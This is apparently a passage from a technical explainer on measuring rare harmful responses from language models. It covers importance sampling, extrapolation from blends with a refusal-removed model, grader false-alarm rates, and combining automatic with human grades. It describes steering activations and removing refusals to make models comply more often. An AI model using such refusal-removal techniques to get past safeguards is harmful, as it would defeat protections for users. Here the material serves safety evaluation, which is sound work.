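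Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, deal with this by keeping the altered model close to the target. They shift the target's internal activations so that it refuses less often, then mix the altered model's word probabilities with the target's own so that every response the target could produce has some chance of appearing. They can also return to the unaltered target after the first few words, so that the remaining words don't affect the weights. To choose the strength of each adjustment, they test combinations on a tenth of the prompts and look for the one closest to the ideal sampling distribution.

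Testing a model once on each request can miss most of the requests it sometimes answers harmfully. On 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, used without jailbreaks, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when tested once with greedy decoding. With 10,000 random runs of each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Importance sampling with 1,000 responses per request mostly agreed with these 10,000 ordinary runs. Angell and colleagues say the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The evidence is weakest for such small probabilities. If the true probability is one in 10,000, the ordinary runs would show one failure on average and none 37% of the time. The researchers excluded requests with no observed failures from the comparison. The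 sample counts also don't appear to include the runs used to choose the altered model.

The method needs access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators can use it only on open models or with the developer's help. A precise estimate for one prompt also may not apply to the same request worded differently. When Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% in the most harmful version. An evaluator interested in a kind of request rather than one exact wording should probably use some of the reruns to test paraphrases.

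Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), use altered models without reweighting the results. They blend Qwen 3 4B with a version whose refusals have been removed, measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolate to estimate the original model's compliance rate. They find that once the rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original. If a blend that is 50% original complies 10% of the time and one that is 70% original complies 1% of the time, the forecast for the original is 0.03%.

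Pernice and Aranguri took HarmBench prompts on which the original model had never complied in 100 runs, and tried to pick out those on which it complied at least once in 100,000 runs. Their method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and did better than importance sampling. This shows that the method ranks prompts well, which it could do without estimating their probabilities accurately. The importance sampling they compared it with drew from the fully altered model, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use to steady the weights. The experiment covers only one small model, and Pernice and Aranguri say that the straight line may not hold elsewhere.

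### Grading errors that look like transient failures

All of these methods count a run as a failure when a grader flags it, and the grader is nearly always another language model when there are hundreds of thousands of responses to grade. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes. Suppose the target fails 0.1% of the time, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 100,000 responses, the grader flags 80 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 safe responses. The observed failure rate is about 1.1%, or about 11 times the true rate, and 93% of the flagged responses are safe.

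Rerunning a prompt makes a false alarm from a grading error more likely. If the target never fails a prompt but the grader wrongly flags 1% of its responses, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% over five runs and 78% over 150. In the results, this looks the same as a real failure that only appeared with more runs. With 10,000 runs per prompt, a grader that wrongly flags one in 10,000 responses would make 63% of safe prompts look unsafe.

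The published results limit how common the grader's false alarms can be. After 10,000 runs per prompt, only 17.9% of prompts had a flagged response from Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms were equally likely on every prompt, they could occur in at most about one in 50,000 responses. Gemma had flagged responses on 290 of 5,694 prompts after 150 runs, which gives a limit of one in 2,900 by the same calculation. Real graders probably make most of their false alarms on a few ambiguous prompts, though, and those would still be mistaken for hidden failures. A model trained to rank prompts for reruns could also learn which prompts the grader tends to misjudge, since the same grader labels both the training results and the reruns.

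### Correcting the observed rate

If q is the observed failure rate and p the true one, then q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1)/0.79, or 0.1%. The formula is correct but unstable when failures are rare, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The table shows the corrected rate for the same observed rate and a sensitivity of 80%.

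| Assumed specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.03% |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.23% |

Humans would have to grade about 38,000 safe responses to estimate the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. With 200 safe responses and two false alarms, the exact interval for the false alarm rate runs from 0.12% to 3.6%, and the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.2%. An error in the sensitivity changes the corrected rate less: if the sensitivity were 60% instead of 80%, the corrected rate would be 0.13%.

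The formula also assumes that the grader makes errors as often in the evaluation as in the sample used to check it. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* shows why this matters. One author graded 200 responses, 100 from each model, without seeing the automatic grades. The grader had flagged 73 of the 96 responses that the author judged to be failures (76% sensitivity) and 17 of the other 104 (84% specificity). With these figures and Qwen's observed rate of 7.54%, the formula gives an impossible failure rate of −15%.

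The sample can't have been typical of the experiment, because the grader flagged 90 of the 200 responses, while a random 100 from each model would have contained about eight flagged responses in total. The paper doesn't say how the responses were chosen. If flagged and passed responses were drawn separately, at random within each group, the sensitivity and specificity don't apply to the full experiment, but the proportions of real failures among flagged responses (81%) and passed responses (21%, or 23 of 110) do. Qwen's true failure rate would then be about 25%, more than three times the reported rate. If difficult cases were picked deliberately, those proportions don't apply either. The sample therefore shows that the grader makes many errors on some responses, but an evaluator can't use it to correct the failure rates.

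A better design is to have humans check every flagged response and a random sample of the passed ones. In the example with 100,000 responses, humans check 1,079 flagged responses and confirm 80 failures. If 3,000 random passed responses contain no failures, then at most about 0.1% of the passed responses are failures, with 95% confidence. The failure rate among the 100,000 responses is then between 0.08% and 0.18%. This design requires about 4,100 human grades. It assumes that the humans grade correctly, but it needs no assumptions about sensitivity or specificity. Correcting a factor model with random tests uses the same principle, with the model's predictions in place of the automatic grades.

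### Combining automatic and human grades

When human grades are scarce, an evaluator can also model the graders themselves. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, extend the factor model from a matrix of models by prompts to a three-dimensional table, or tensor, of models by prompts by graders. Each grader k gets a vector g, alongside the vectors u for model i and v for prompt j, and the score is

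sᵢⱼₖ = uᵢ₁vⱼ₁gₖ₁ + uᵢ₂vⱼ₂gₖ₂ + … + uᵢᵣvⱼᵣgₖᵣ

where r is now the number of factors. A higher score makes a better grade more likely. The probability of each grade comes from the same S-shaped curve as in other logistic factor models, with one cutoff between each pair of neighbouring grades.

For example, suppose the first factor is polish and the second is accuracy, and that multiplying a model's entries by a prompt's gives (1, −1). An automatic grader with the vector (1.5, 0) gives weight only to polish, so its score is 1.5. A human grader with the vector (0.5, 1.5) gives a score of −1. With a single cutoff at zero, the response has an 82% chance of passing the automatic grader and a 27% chance of passing the human one. The automatic grade is wrong here, but it still helps to estimate the model's and the prompt's entries for polish.

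The researchers fit the tensor in two steps:

1. Use the plentiful automatic grades to estimate the vectors of the models, the prompts and the automatic graders.
2. Keep those vectors fixed, and use the human grades to estimate only the human vector and its cutoffs.

With ten factors and a five-level scale, the second step estimates just 14 numbers.

The method was tested on three benchmarks: one of image generation, one of graded text responses (BigGen Bench), and one of votes between pairs of chatbot responses (LMArena). It predicted held-out human grades better than statistical models fitted to human grades alone. With 10% of the human grades, it could tell some of the AI models apart within single categories of prompts. It also predicted an AI model's average score fairly well without any human grades of that model, although two of the three benchmarks included only four AI models.

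The intervals from this method don't account for errors in the first step. Maia Polo and colleagues treat the vectors from that step as exact, reasoning that automatic grades are cheap enough to collect in very large numbers. But grading the same response more often doesn't show how the model would answer on another run. BigGen Bench has one response for each model and prompt, so if a response happens to be unusually bad, every automatic grade is based on it, and the fitted vectors can represent a one-off failure as a lasting weakness. An optional third step adjusts all the vectors to fit the human grades. This often improves the predictions, but the researchers warn that it makes the intervals invalid.

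The second step can learn only how humans weigh factors that the automatic grades reveal. If every automatic grader misses a certain kind of dangerous answer, no factor represents it. A small human sample is unlikely to expose the gap when failures are rare. For example, a tenth of the human grades in BigGen Bench is 278, and a sample of that size has a 76% chance of containing no failures if the failure rate is 0.1%.
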